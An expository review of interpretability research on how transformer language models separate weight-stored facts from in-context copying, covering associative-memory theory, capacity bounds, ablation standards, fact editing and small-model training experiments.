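# Separating Stored Facts from Pattern Matching Inside Transformer Language Models

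## Stored facts, pattern matching and mixed representations

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most of today's large models are transformers, a neural-network design introduced in 2017. Given the words "The capital of France is", such a model will very likely continue with "Paris". It can produce this answer in two different ways. The model may have learned the link between France and Paris during training and stored it in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Or the answer may appear earlier in the prompt, in which case the model only has to find it and copy it.

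Stored facts and pattern matching look the same in a model's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies neural networks by examining their internal computations, try to tell them apart. One practical reason is that someone who wants to correct a fact in a model would like to know where it is stored. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) give another in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They point out that people want a model to follow the prompt when its weights are out of date, but to rely on its weights when somebody has planted false information in the prompt.

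### From "The capital of France is" to "Paris"

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. These five common words typically make five tokens. Each token corresponds to one row of a large table, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole computation as a long series of additions.

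Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which many authors call a "feed-forward network". The attention block consists of several attention heads. At the position of "is", a head computes a query from the vector there, and a key from the vector at that position and at every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head then multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrices, takes their weighted sum and adds the result to the stream at "is". Information about "France" can reach the last position only through attention.

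An MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Ferrando and colleagues follow Mor Geva and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 to treat the layer as a lookup. Each neuron has a key, which measures how well the incoming vector fits some pattern, and a value, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

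After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "is" with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The results are scores, which a final step turns into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the score of any token is a sum too:

score of "Paris" = share of the starting vector + shares of all attention heads + shares of all MLP layers

Each component's share is the dot product of the vector it added and the vocabulary vector for "Paris". This leaves out a normalisation step, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats as a common rescaling for any given input. The sum counts only direct contributions. An MLP layer that adds information about France at the position of "France" has no direct share in the score at "is", even if the answer depends heavily on it, because an attention head still has to carry its output to that position.

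### A false capital in the prompt

Researchers can put copying and recall in conflict by giving a model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London," and then asking it for the capital of France. The model answers "London" if it copies from the prompt and "Paris" if it recalls the stored fact.

Yu and colleagues built 62,992 prompts of this kind by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals, and ran them through Pythia and GPT-2, two families of openly available models. The models named one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time. The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models gave the stored answer. Larger models, up to the biggest Pythia tested at 2.8 billion parameters, also gave the stored answer more often. The researchers then measured how much each attention head contributed to the two cities' scores. In one Pythia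 model they found a single head that pushed towards the stored answer. When they multiplied its value vector by −0.7, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the stored one 4%. They add that the head may also have other functions.

So the model produces the two answers through at least partly different routes, but both involve retrieval from an associative memory, a system that stores pairs of keys and values and returns a value when it receives the matching key or something close to it. In in-context matching, the model's heads compute keys and values for the words in the false sentence as the model processes it, and a later query that matches the key at "London" retrieves the value there. The best-known case is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. For a stored fact, the keys and values are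 in the weights, where they were learned in training and stay the same for every prompt. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) distinguishes a short-term memory of the current text in the attention layers from a persistent memory in the MLP layers. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, applying it in transformers only to associations that the model learns in training. The wider usage seems more helpful because it makes clear that the two processes differ only in where the keys and values are.

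A stored fact is an association in the weights that the model can use without being given the answer in the prompt. When a model names the capital of France, the prompt has to mention France but doesn't have to supply Paris. In-context matching completes text by finding a similar earlier passage in the prompt and reusing what followed it. This procedure is also stored in the weights, but the content comes from the prompt. Much of the literature instead uses the terms parametric and contextual knowledge, which don't correspond exactly to stored facts and in-context matching. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025), for example, tests contextual knowledge partly with mathematical word problems and film reviews, which require much more than copying.

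Attention heads can also store facts under these definitions, so the division between facts and context doesn't match the division between MLP layers and attention. A head has its own weight matrices, and a matrix that turns "France" into "Paris" as the head moves information between positions stores a fact, just as an MLP layer could. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families and found that Qwen-based models, unlike the GPT models of earlier work, concentrate factual recall more in attention than in the MLP layers.

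"Pattern matching" also has a looser and more polemical use, for the claim that a model relies on shallow statistics about which words follow which and has no grasp of what the words are about. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this the deflationary view. They argue that findings from inside the models make it increasingly hard to hold, while granting that shallow word statistics still operate alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. This dispute is separate from the distinction between stored facts and in-context matching. A model that produces "Paris" from its weights merely because the word string is common would be pattern matching in the critics' sense, whereas finding the right party's name thirty pages back in a contract is in-context matching and may not be shallow.

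### One vector, many items

It is easy to record what each component adds to the residual stream by running the model and saving every output before the addition. But each component receives only the sum, which doesn't show where its parts came from. When a late attention head adds "Paris" at the last position, it may be carrying a fact that an MLP layer looked up, copying "Paris" from an earlier sentence, or doing both, and the vector it adds can be the same in every case. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) treats weight matrices as associative memories and notes that their inputs are often sums of several token vectors, whereas the simple theory assumes a single key.

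*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts that set a fact against a false statement, and found two attention heads that strongly favoured the fact. These heads attended mainly to the false answer, not to the subject, as would be expected if they were retrieving the fact. Disabling both cut the model's rate of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The rate was already low because this small model nearly always copied the false answer. The heads plausibly lower the score of the word they attend to, which helps the stored answer without retrieving it. If so, labelling them "fact heads" based on their effect alone would misdescribe the mechanism.

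The items inside the vector also overlap. A vector of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably has to represent far more things than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by using directions that overlap slightly, which causes interference between items. Suppose two directions, each of length one, have a dot product of 0.05, where 0 means no overlap. If one item is present at strength 10, it adds 0.5 to any reading of the other, whether or not the other is present. This much interference is harmless, but the total from several thousand overlapping items may not be.

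Neurons show a related kind of mixing. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on each of them. This makes it hard to tell whether two abilities share a mechanism by disabling a neuron. For example, disabling one to remove a fact about France might also impair copying, even if recall and copying have only that neuron in common.

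Superposition would explain why polysemantic neurons are so common, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

### Where is the fact stored?

The question of where a model stores a fact can mean which weights hold the association, which components bring the answer into the residual stream on a given prompt, or at which position and after which layer the answer becomes readable. Some of the disagreement in the field comes from treating these as one question.

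A model stores facts in its weights, where they remain even when it isn't running. The most direct evidence of storage comes from changing weights and checking whether the model's answer for the capital of France changes while its answer for Italy stays the same. Retrieval happens only during a run. An attention head may carry "Paris" from the position of "France" to the position of "is" without storing any information about either, so disabling it removes the answer but leaves the stored fact intact. Readability is whether a researcher can decode the fact from the vectors computed during a run. The researcher can take the residual stream at any point, compare it with the vocabulary vectors as the model does at the end, and see whether "Paris" scores high. It might score high at "France" well before it does at "is". Barez and colleagues warn that decoding information this way doesn't establish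 that the model uses it.

Even short summaries of the literature can confuse where a model stores facts with how it retrieves them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues as showing that attention transports the subject and MLP layers do the lookup. Yu and colleagues describe the same study as showing that attention heads extract the fact from the position of the subject. These accounts of retrieval differ, but both are compatible with facts being stored in MLP layers. Similarly, the paper on Qwen models draws a conclusion about where facts are stored from evidence about recall, and that step needs a separate argument.

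The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" must occur many times in the training text, so a model could continue it the way it continues a song lyric. This ability to continue a training passage word for word is called verbatim memorization. A fact in the fuller sense survives rewording, so the model also answers "Paris" when the question about the French capital is phrased differently or asked in German. According to Beckmann and Queloz, when a model has stored a fact, an internal representation of one thing leads to an internal representation of the other, and many phrasings can activate either, whereas a memorized string is only a likely sequence of words.

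Barez and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Their method disables a component, records the effect on each of a set of paraphrases, and subtracts from one the ratio of the effect's variance to its mean square. Identical effects score 1, effects that average out to zero score 0, and real cases will often fall in between. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists as a recognised kind of knowledge conflict the case where a model's stored knowledge yields different answers to the same question phrased differently.

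### Standards for a separation

Suppose a model names 80% of capitals correctly and copies correctly from the prompt 90% of the time. A researcher suspects that a certain set of neurons holds the capitals and ablates it, that is, removes or neutralises it. Recall drops to 20% and copying to 85%. (These numbers are invented; the measures are those of Barez and colleagues.)

Necessity is the fraction of performance lost, here 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. Selectivity, which Barez and colleagues call specificity, is the effect on the target ability divided by the sum of the effects on all the abilities tested, here 60/(60 + 5), or about 0.92. Sufficiency needs the reverse experiment, which keeps these neurons as they are, replaces all other activations with neutral ones, and measures how much of the 80% remains. Very little would probably remain for the capitals, because the neurons can't look anything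 up unless other parts of the model pass "France" to them and pass the result on. A fair test of sufficiency has to include those parts. Barez and colleagues also want a comparison with random sets of the same size.

Each measure can mislead. Transformers often hold information redundantly, so a part may seem unnecessary only because another part does the same work. Selectivity depends on which other abilities the researcher tested, and on whether the term refers to selective damage or selective response. Beckmann and Queloz discuss an example of selective response, a feature inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activated most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge appeared in the input. The evidence that this feature affects what the model writes came from a separate experiment, in which researchers amplified the feature and the model steered every conversation to the bridge.

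The invented result is a dissociation, since the damage impaired recall and largely spared copying. On its own, it is weak evidence. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, which deals with magnetic stimulation of the human brain, explains that one of the two tasks may be less sensitive than the other, or one of the processes may be harder to measure. The same concern applies to language models. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) switched models from recall to copying and back by adding vectors to their activations. They could trigger copying from various places in the input, but restoring recall was more fragile. Yu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 2023. If recall is easier to disrupt than copying, almost any crude damage will impair it first.

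A double dissociation answers this worry. It requires a second set of components whose removal harms copying but spares recall, and no difference in fragility can explain both results. The idea comes from neuropsychology. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had to explain what heat does to a rubber band. With its "language neurons" set to zero, the model got the physics right but the grammar wrong, and zeroing its "physical reasoning neurons" had the opposite effect. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) makes the corresponding prediction for factual recall and multi-step reasoning.

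A result of this kind also has to hold up when the prompts change. *Memory vs. Context?* describes a 2025 follow-up to the false-capital experiment in which heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured memory could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. A double dissociation also doesn't prove that a model has separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial older literature in which distributed networks, the class that includes transformers, produced double dissociations without having separable modules. If removing one set of neurons harms recall and removing another harms copying, the two abilities rely on the model's parts in different proportions. Showing that each ability has its own dedicated parts also requires evidence of sufficiency.

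## Theory: how a layer can work as an associative memory

Recall and copying can share components because a single weight matrix can hold many associations on top of one another. A small example that can be worked by hand shows why stored facts are hard to isolate and how a memory that holds every fact correctly can still return the wrong one.

### A sum of outer products

Suppose a layer has to store several pairs of vectors, each with a key k (the representation of France, say) and a value v (the representation of Paris). The outer product of a pair, written v kᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in v times the b-th number in k. Multiplying this matrix by a query vector q gives v(k · q), which is the value scaled by how well the query matches the key. The memory is the sum of these matrices, so its output is the sum of their outputs:

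W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Wq = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … + vₙ(kₙ · q)

The answer is the candidate value with the highest dot product with Wq, much as a language model scores its next token. Teuvo Kohonen described this design in 1972 as a correlation matrix memory, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Many authors call the design a Hebbian memory, after the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when they are active together.

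For example, three values v₁, v₂ and v₃ of length one, all at right angles to one another, could have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The keys also have length one, but three keys can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the third overlaps the other two. Because the values don't overlap, each value's score is the dot product of its key with the query.

| Query | Score of v₁ | Score of v₂ | Score of v₃ | Value returned | Lead over nearest rival |
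|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the first key | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | v₁ | 0.4 |
| (0, 1), the second key | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | v₂ | 0.2 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the third key | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | v₃ | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.92), a disturbed second key | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.976 | v₃ | 0.056 |

Each exact key returns its own value, but the output for the second key is v₂ + 0.8v₃. The unwanted 0.8v₃ is cross-talk, the contribution of other stored items to a lookup. The decoding margin is the score of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, here 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

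In the last row, the query is a disturbed version of the second key. The score of v₂ drops only from 1 to 0.92, but the score of v₃ rises above it, so the right answer has a margin of −0.056. The matrix is unchanged and works as designed, since the disturbed query is closer to the third key than to the second.

When the vectors contain no zeros, every pair adds something to every weight in the matrix, so no weight holds the France pair alone. Anyone who knows the pair's two vectors can still remove it by subtracting their outer product. In the example, subtracting v₃k₃ᵀ raises the margin of the second pair from 0.2 to 1. Replacing v₃ with a new value v₄ also changes the output for the second key, by 0.8(v₄ − v₃). Rank-one editing of pretrained models builds on the same arithmetic and is prone to the same side effect.

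### Two ways to read an MLP layer

Leaving out bias terms, an MLP layer with m neurons computes

MLP(x) = v₁σ(k₁ · x) + v₂σ(k₂ · x) + … + vₘσ(kₘ · x)

where σ is the nonlinear function, the keys are the rows of the first matrix and the values are the columns of the second. This is the linear memory with σ applied to each match, and it puts the lookup that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 into a formula. If one takes the lookup literally, each neuron is a slot, and a fact could sit in one of them.

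The second matrix alone can also be read as a linear memory whose key is the whole list of neuron activations. Each fact then involves many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many facts. The formula is the same under both readings, but disabling one neuron should delete a fact if neurons are slots, and should slightly reduce the margins of many facts if the memory is distributed.

The nonlinear function matters when an answer depends on two things together. Suppose the residual stream contains the sum of a vector for "France" and a vector for "capital". A matrix alone maps each vector separately and adds the results, so it has no output specific to the combination. An MLP neuron can detect the combination. If each vector adds 1 to the neuron's input and its bias is −1.5, it outputs 0 when only one vector is present and 0.5 when both are. *Birth of a Transformer* describes this ability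 to combine subject and relation as a benefit of MLP layers.

### Attention as a memory of the prompt

A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982, stores patterns and restores a whole pattern from a damaged copy. The classical version with d units holds only about 0.14d patterns, as Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, recount. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that a modern version of the network, with continuous values, updates its state by the same formula that transformers use for attention:

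output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(β kᵢ · q) / Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ · q)

In the Hopfield network the keys and values are the same stored patterns, whereas an attention head computes them with separate matrices. The number β sets how sharply the weights favour the best match. Querying the earlier example with the second key at β = 1 gives a blend of 46% v₂, 37% v₃ and 17% v₁. At β = 10 the blend is 88% v₂ and 12% v₃. The exponential suppresses cross-talk so strongly that the number of patterns these networks can store grows exponentially with the dimension. However, the disturbed query still returns 64% v₃ at β = 10, because it is nearer to the wrong key.

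In a transformer, this memory holds the keys and values that each head computes from the prompt, so a new prompt replaces them all. Wu, Hsiao and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval*, extend the idea from copying to learning a task from examples in the prompt. They treat the examples as the memory set of a modern Hopfield model and analyze this for one-layer attention models.

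The linear memory instead describes the facts that a head can store in its own weights. The head's value and output matrices together form a linear map from the attended vector to the vector the head adds to the residual stream, and that map can be a sum of outer products like W.

### How many associations fit

The simplest way to avoid cross-talk is to use one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 among zeros and so never overlap. Only d of them exist in d dimensions, so a d-by-d matrix can store only d associations with them. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that random vectors allow far more. If the keys and values point in random directions and every key has a different value, the plain sum of outer products returns the right value for all N keys, with high probability, once d² exceeds N times a power of log N.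 The capacity is then roughly d², the number of weights in the matrix.

A rough calculation shows where d² comes from. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. When one pair is looked up, each other pair adds about (1/√d) × (1/√d) = 1/d to a rival's score, and N contributions with random signs add up to about √N/d. The right answer scores about 1 and must exceed the highest of N rival scores, which is about √(2 log N) times the typical one. The limit therefore lies near √(2N log N)/d = 1, or d² = 2N log N. Barnfield and colleagues prove that this is the exact threshold for random Gaussian vectors in the limit of large d, when any matrix is allowed. They also prove that the plain sum suffices if the 2 is replaced by any constant above 8.

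For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, these formulas give about 13,000 associations for the plain sum and 46,500 for the best possible matrix, compared with 1,000 for one-hot vectors. These figures are only rough estimates at this size. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the 46,500 to about 67,000.

These capacities assume that the right answer must rank first. Barnfield and colleagues also study a looser requirement, that it rank near the top. By their formula, the same matrix could hold about 123,000 associations if nearly all the right answers had to rank only in the top 1% of candidates. They note that this looser requirement can be useful when later layers refine the result. A layer might then contribute to recall without making "Paris" the top answer by itself, and a search for the one layer that produces the answer would miss that contribution.

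Nichani and colleagues prove a matching result for MLPs. A layer with m neurons and d-dimensional inputs has 2md weights and can store on the order of md associations, again up to log factors. No layer can do much better with the same number of weights. A model that can store any assignment of M possible answers to N questions needs at least N log₂ M bits, because each assignment requires a different setting of the weights. For 10,000 facts with 10,000 possible answers, that is about 133,000 bits.

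Storing one fact per neuron takes far more weights than the distributed constructions do. It needs 2d weights per fact, or 2,000 when d is 1,000, whereas the number they need per fact grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, or a power of that logarithm. Training experiments on synthetic facts have found that transformers store facts at close to the best possible rate, which is indirect evidence against the one-fact-per-neuron picture, at least for models near capacity.

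Without the requirement that every key have a different answer, the capacity of a linear memory may fall back to d. Real facts often share answers; for example, many people were born in London.

### The same facts in attention or in the MLP

To prove a result about whole transformers, Nichani and colleagues designed a small task. Each prompt contains a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital", among filler tokens, and the model has to produce the answer at the end. Different relations never share an answer. The researchers prove that a transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer can reach perfect accuracy in two quite different ways.

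In one construction that uses only attention, the key and query matrices make the heads attend to the subject and the relation and ignore the filler. The value and output matrices turn "France" into the sum of all answers about France (its capital, its president and so on) and "capital" into the sum of all capitals. Paris is in both sums, so it scores about 2, while every other answer scores at most about 1. The construction therefore picks Paris without any component representing the pair "France and capital" as a unit.

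In the other construction, attention passes the vectors for "France" and "capital" on unchanged, and the MLP stores the answer for each combination. The number of weights the MLP needs is then roughly proportional to the number of facts. The attention layer must still be large enough to pick the subjects and relations out of the filler. When Nichani and colleagues trained small models on the task, the number of facts they could store grew linearly with the total number of weights, and more attention weights could make up for a smaller MLP and vice versa.

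Both constructions give the same answers on every prompt in the task, so behaviour alone can't reveal where a model stores its facts. Disabling the attention heads can't reveal it either, because that would destroy recall in both models, although the heads store the facts in one and only deliver the subject and relation in the other. Disabling the MLP would distinguish them. These are one-layer models with random token vectors, but if even this simple architecture can store facts in either place, there is little reason to expect the transformer design to determine where larger models store them. It is therefore unsurprising that findings differ between GPT and Qwen models. A trained model may also split its facts between the attention heads and the MLP, in which case the proportion in each is what needs to be measured.

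Nichani and colleagues also analysed how a simplified attention model learns the task when there are many more subjects than relations. The model first learns which answers go with each relation and ignores the subject, so at this stage it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. It later learns which of those answers goes with each subject.

### MLPs as Hebbian memories

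Most recent language models use gated MLPs. A gated MLP multiplies the input by two matrices, A and G, and applies a nonlinear function to the result from G. It then multiplies the two results element by element and multiplies the product by a third matrix, B. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) write everything before B as a feature map φ, so that MLP(x) = Bφ(x).

A few lines of algebra show their equivalence. Let xᵢ be F example inputs and yᵢ the MLP's outputs for them. The Hebbian sum of outer products yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ, divided by F, equals BΣ, because yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ) and Σ is the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, a step known as whitening, gives back B exactly. So the MLP is a Hebbian memory that measures the similarity of two inputs x and z by φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(z).

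Whitening corrects for the overlap between keys. If the worked example contained only its second and third pairs, the plain sum would still return v₂ + 0.8v₃ for the second key, but the whitened sum would return v₂ alone.

The equivalence is an identity that requires enough varied examples for Σ to have an inverse. The examples don't have to be facts, because the yᵢ are whatever the MLP outputs, and the identity holds even for an untrained MLP with random weights. It therefore gives a way to write an MLP as a memory without identifying what the MLP has memorized.

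The more substantial result is a way to build an MLP that stores a chosen list of facts without training. Garcia and colleagues fill A and G with random numbers, leave out the nonlinear function, and set B to the sum of the outer products of each value with its key's features. On average, the similarity between a key and a query is then the square of their dot product. Squaring shrinks partial overlaps and leaves a perfect match at 1. In the worked example, it would raise the three margins from 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36.

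To find out how many facts fit, they split the margin of fact i over a rival j into two parts, writing K for the similarity:

margin = (vᵢ − vⱼ) · vᵢ K(kᵢ, kᵢ) + Σₜ≠ᵢ (vᵢ − vⱼ) · vₜ K(kₜ, kᵢ)

The term before the sum is the signal, and the sum over all other facts is the cross-talk. In the worked example, comparing the second pair with the third gives 1 − 0.8 with the plain dot product and 1 − 0.64 with its square. For F facts with random keys and values, the signal is about 1 and the cross-talk is at most a constant times √(F log F / (md)). The margin stays positive if md grows in proportion to F log F, which is the slowest growth possible under the counting argument when each weight has a fixed number of bits.

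In tests with exact keys, the earlier MLP construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times more parameters to store the same number of facts than the best version of the new recipe, which finds its matrices by least squares instead of drawing them at random. MLPs trained by gradient descent needed 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than this best version.

### Noisy queries and exchangeable MLPs

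Inside a transformer, the MLP's query only approximates the key, because it comes from attention, which returns a weighted average and never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero. Garcia and colleagues measured this in one-layer transformers that had to find a key token among meaningless ones, and found that the query was further from the key when there were more meaningless tokens.

They then inserted MLPs of different widths, each trained separately on 2,048 facts. An MLP on its own gave the right answer to every exact key as soon as its smallest margin was above zero. The complete transformer kept making mistakes until the margin was well above zero, because its queries don't match the keys exactly, like the disturbed query in the worked example. In a separate test, the smallest margin fell roughly linearly as they added noise to the keys, so a larger margin lets the MLP tolerate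 more error in the query. According to their theory, an MLP of this kind tolerates less noise as the number of facts grows.

Giorlandino and colleagues studied the matrix that stores as many associations as possible and found that it raises the correct scores only just above the highest incorrect ones. Such a matrix would presumably tolerate very little noise, so a memory that follows an attention layer would need to store fewer associations than the theoretical limit or receive less noisy queries.

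Because the constructed MLPs are self-contained, Garcia and colleagues could edit facts by swapping one MLP for another. They trained a one-layer transformer around an MLP that stored 16,384 book-author pairs. To change 10% of the authors, they trained a new MLP on the full revised list and swapped it for the old one, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Their editing score combines success on the changed facts, success on reworded prompts and accuracy on the unchanged facts. Swapping scored 0.999, while the best of three methods that adjust the existing weights scored 0.550. With MLPs built by the recipe instead of trained, swapping still scored above 0.98, compared with 0.847 for the best alternative.

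Someone editing a real language model couldn't use this procedure, because it requires a complete list of what the MLP should store. The transformer was also designed to suit the procedure. Each book title was a single token, a second small network handled the ordinary language, and the attention layer's value and output matrices were frozen so that they couldn't learn facts.

A related experiment by Garcia and colleagues showed that this last precaution matters. They compared two tests of how many facts a transformer can store. The strict test required the transformer to keep working after they replaced its MLP with one that stored different facts. The lenient test required only correct answers about the facts it had been trained with, and by that standard it stored 2 to 8 times more facts for the same number of parameters. They infer that the attention layer had been storing some of the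 facts. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the trade-off that Nichani and colleagues proved, and it comes from a model with an MLP built for storing facts.

### Keys in real models

The simple capacity formulas assume that keys and values point in random directions, but vectors in real language models cluster together. Garcia and colleagues derive a more general bound for clustered vectors, in which the required number of parameters grows with how much the keys overlap, how much the values overlap, and how far the two overlaps coincide. The worst case is a query that also activates the facts whose answers are easiest to confuse with the right one. A memory of capitals might well have this problem if similar countries have similar keys and their capitals have similar values.

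To test the formulas on realistic vectors, they ran Wikipedia text through Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP in its middle layer. They then built their own MLPs to store samples of these pairs. The margins followed the general bound closely for up to 128 pairs, and the number of parameters grew at the predicted rate for up to 16,384 pairs. The recipe therefore works with vectors from a real model, but the pairs came from arbitrary tokens, and the test is not evidence of how Qwen's own MLP stores facts.

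Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) studied the memories in trained GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B models in their workshop paper, *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?* They treated the second MLP matrix as a linear memory, with the neuron activations as its keys, and measured the angles between the keys. A linear memory has little cross-talk only if its keys are nearly at right angles to each other. The keys for randomly selected tokens were relatively close to right angles, but those for the subject tokens used in factual recall were significantly further from them.

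The assumption is therefore least accurate in the cases that most depend on it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that editing one fact may disturb related ones, as happened when v₄ replaced v₃ in the worked example. But the angles between keys measure only the potential for cross-talk. As whitening shows, a suitable matrix can cancel the effect of overlapping keys if there aren't too many of them, and training may find such a matrix. Measuring the actual cross-talk would also require examining the matrix and the values.

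### From constructions to trained models

A proof that some setting of the weights stores a million facts doesn't show that training finds that setting or a similar one. The plain sum of outer products is the best candidate for what training finds, since Nichani and colleagues show that a single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces it. But training takes many steps, and the results here suggest that it arrives at a different solution. Giorlandino and colleagues found that fully trained matrices clearly outperform the plain sum, and that the optimal matrix stores associations by a different mechanism. Gradient-trained MLPs also need fewer parameters than the best constructed ones to store the same number of facts, which again suggests that training finds a different solution. A search of a trained matrix for an outer product of "Paris" and "France" may therefore fail even if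 the matrix stores the fact perfectly.

Impossibility results carry over better to trained models, because they cover every setting of the weights, including those that training reaches. But the counting argument assumes that any answer could go with any question. A model can store its facts with less capacity if they follow a pattern. For instance, most capital cities have names typical of their country's language.

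A fact in these theorems is also narrower than a fact in the fuller sense, because it is only one key vector paired with one value vector. Nothing guarantees that a reworded question will produce a key close enough to retrieve the value. That depends on the layers before the memory, which the theorems leave out or reduce to a single attention layer.

Nichani and colleagues end by asking how far larger models use similar constructions, and whether one can test if a specific fact is stored in the attention matrices or the MLP. A companion post, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia and colleagues, 2026), still lists among its open questions how MLPs function in pretrained models and how attention and MLP layers divide the work in deeper ones.

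## Controlled experiments: small models trained on known facts

The capacity theorems show what a transformer's weights could hold. To find out what training puts there, researchers train small models from scratch on text they wrote, so they know in advance where each answer has to come from. If an invented person has the same birthplace in every training document, a model that gives the birthplace from the name alone must have stored it. When the pairing between two symbols changes from one document to the next, the model has to find the pairing in the prompt, because no stored association can predict it. Researchers can also stop training at any step and check which of these abilities the model has by then.

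### Fixed pairs and changing pairs

Bietti and colleagues, in *Birth of a Transformer*, combine both kinds of prediction in one stream of characters. After most characters, the next one follows the frequencies of a small Shakespeare corpus, which are the same in every sequence. A few characters are triggers. For each new sequence, the researchers randomly draw a partner for every trigger, and the partner always comes right after its trigger in that sequence. A model can't predict the partner the first time a trigger appears, but it can after that by looking back at what followed the trigger earlier.

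A standard two-layer transformer predicted these later partners with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and with over 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. The two-layer models had formed an induction head. With constant triggers, this head responded only to the characters that had served as triggers in training. Even here, in-context matching relied on some stored associations, since the attention layer had stored which characters to look up, although their partners came from the prompt.

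To see what each matrix stores, the researchers simplified the model. They froze the vectors for characters and positions at random values and replaced the MLP layers with a single feed-forward matrix. Three of the four matrices left to train belong to the induction head. For each matrix they wrote down the sum of outer products that would do its job perfectly. Writing eᵢ for the input vector of character i and uⱼ for the vocabulary vector of character j, the ideal feed-forward matrix is

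W = Σ log p(j | i) uⱼeᵢᵀ

where p(j | i) is the fixed probability that j follows i, and the sum runs over all pairs. The probe for an attention matrix takes every key in its ideal memory and records how often the trained matrix gives the right value the highest score. For the feed-forward matrix, the researchers measured how far its predictions, taken alone, were from the true frequencies.

The feed-forward matrix learned the fixed frequencies early. The induction head's output matrix, which turns an attended character into a prediction, also improved quickly. Copying barely improved at first, then improved rapidly once the matrices that determine where the model attends had learned their pairs.

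Further runs, without the feed-forward matrix, showed why the output matrix has to learn first. The attending matrices learned nothing during the 300 steps in which the researchers froze the output matrix. When they froze the attending matrices instead, the output matrix still learned its associations. Untrained attention spreads evenly over the whole sequence, which always contains the right partner, while other characters are no more common than usual. Over many sequences, the output matrix can learn from this difference. Once it has learned the associations, the attending matrices can learn to favor one position over another.

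Late in training, the probe scores for the output matrix and the feed-forward matrix worsened slightly. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward matrix had started to use the induction head's output, which helps determine whether the model copies or follows the fixed frequencies. If so, the two memories began to mix even though the model was designed with a separate matrix for each.

### Generic words and noisy gradients

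Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, used a single trigger and added a second character that could follow it. Half the time the trigger's partner for that sequence follows it, and half the time a generic character does, the same one in all sequences. The generic character represents words like "the", which can follow almost any preposition.

The trained two-layer model correctly gave the generic character a probability of about 0.5. When the researchers removed the second MLP layer, the probability of the sequence's own partner rose to about 0.98. The attention head had learned to attend to places where the partner followed the trigger and to skip places where the generic character followed it. In this model, the MLP layer stored the association and the attention head did the copying.

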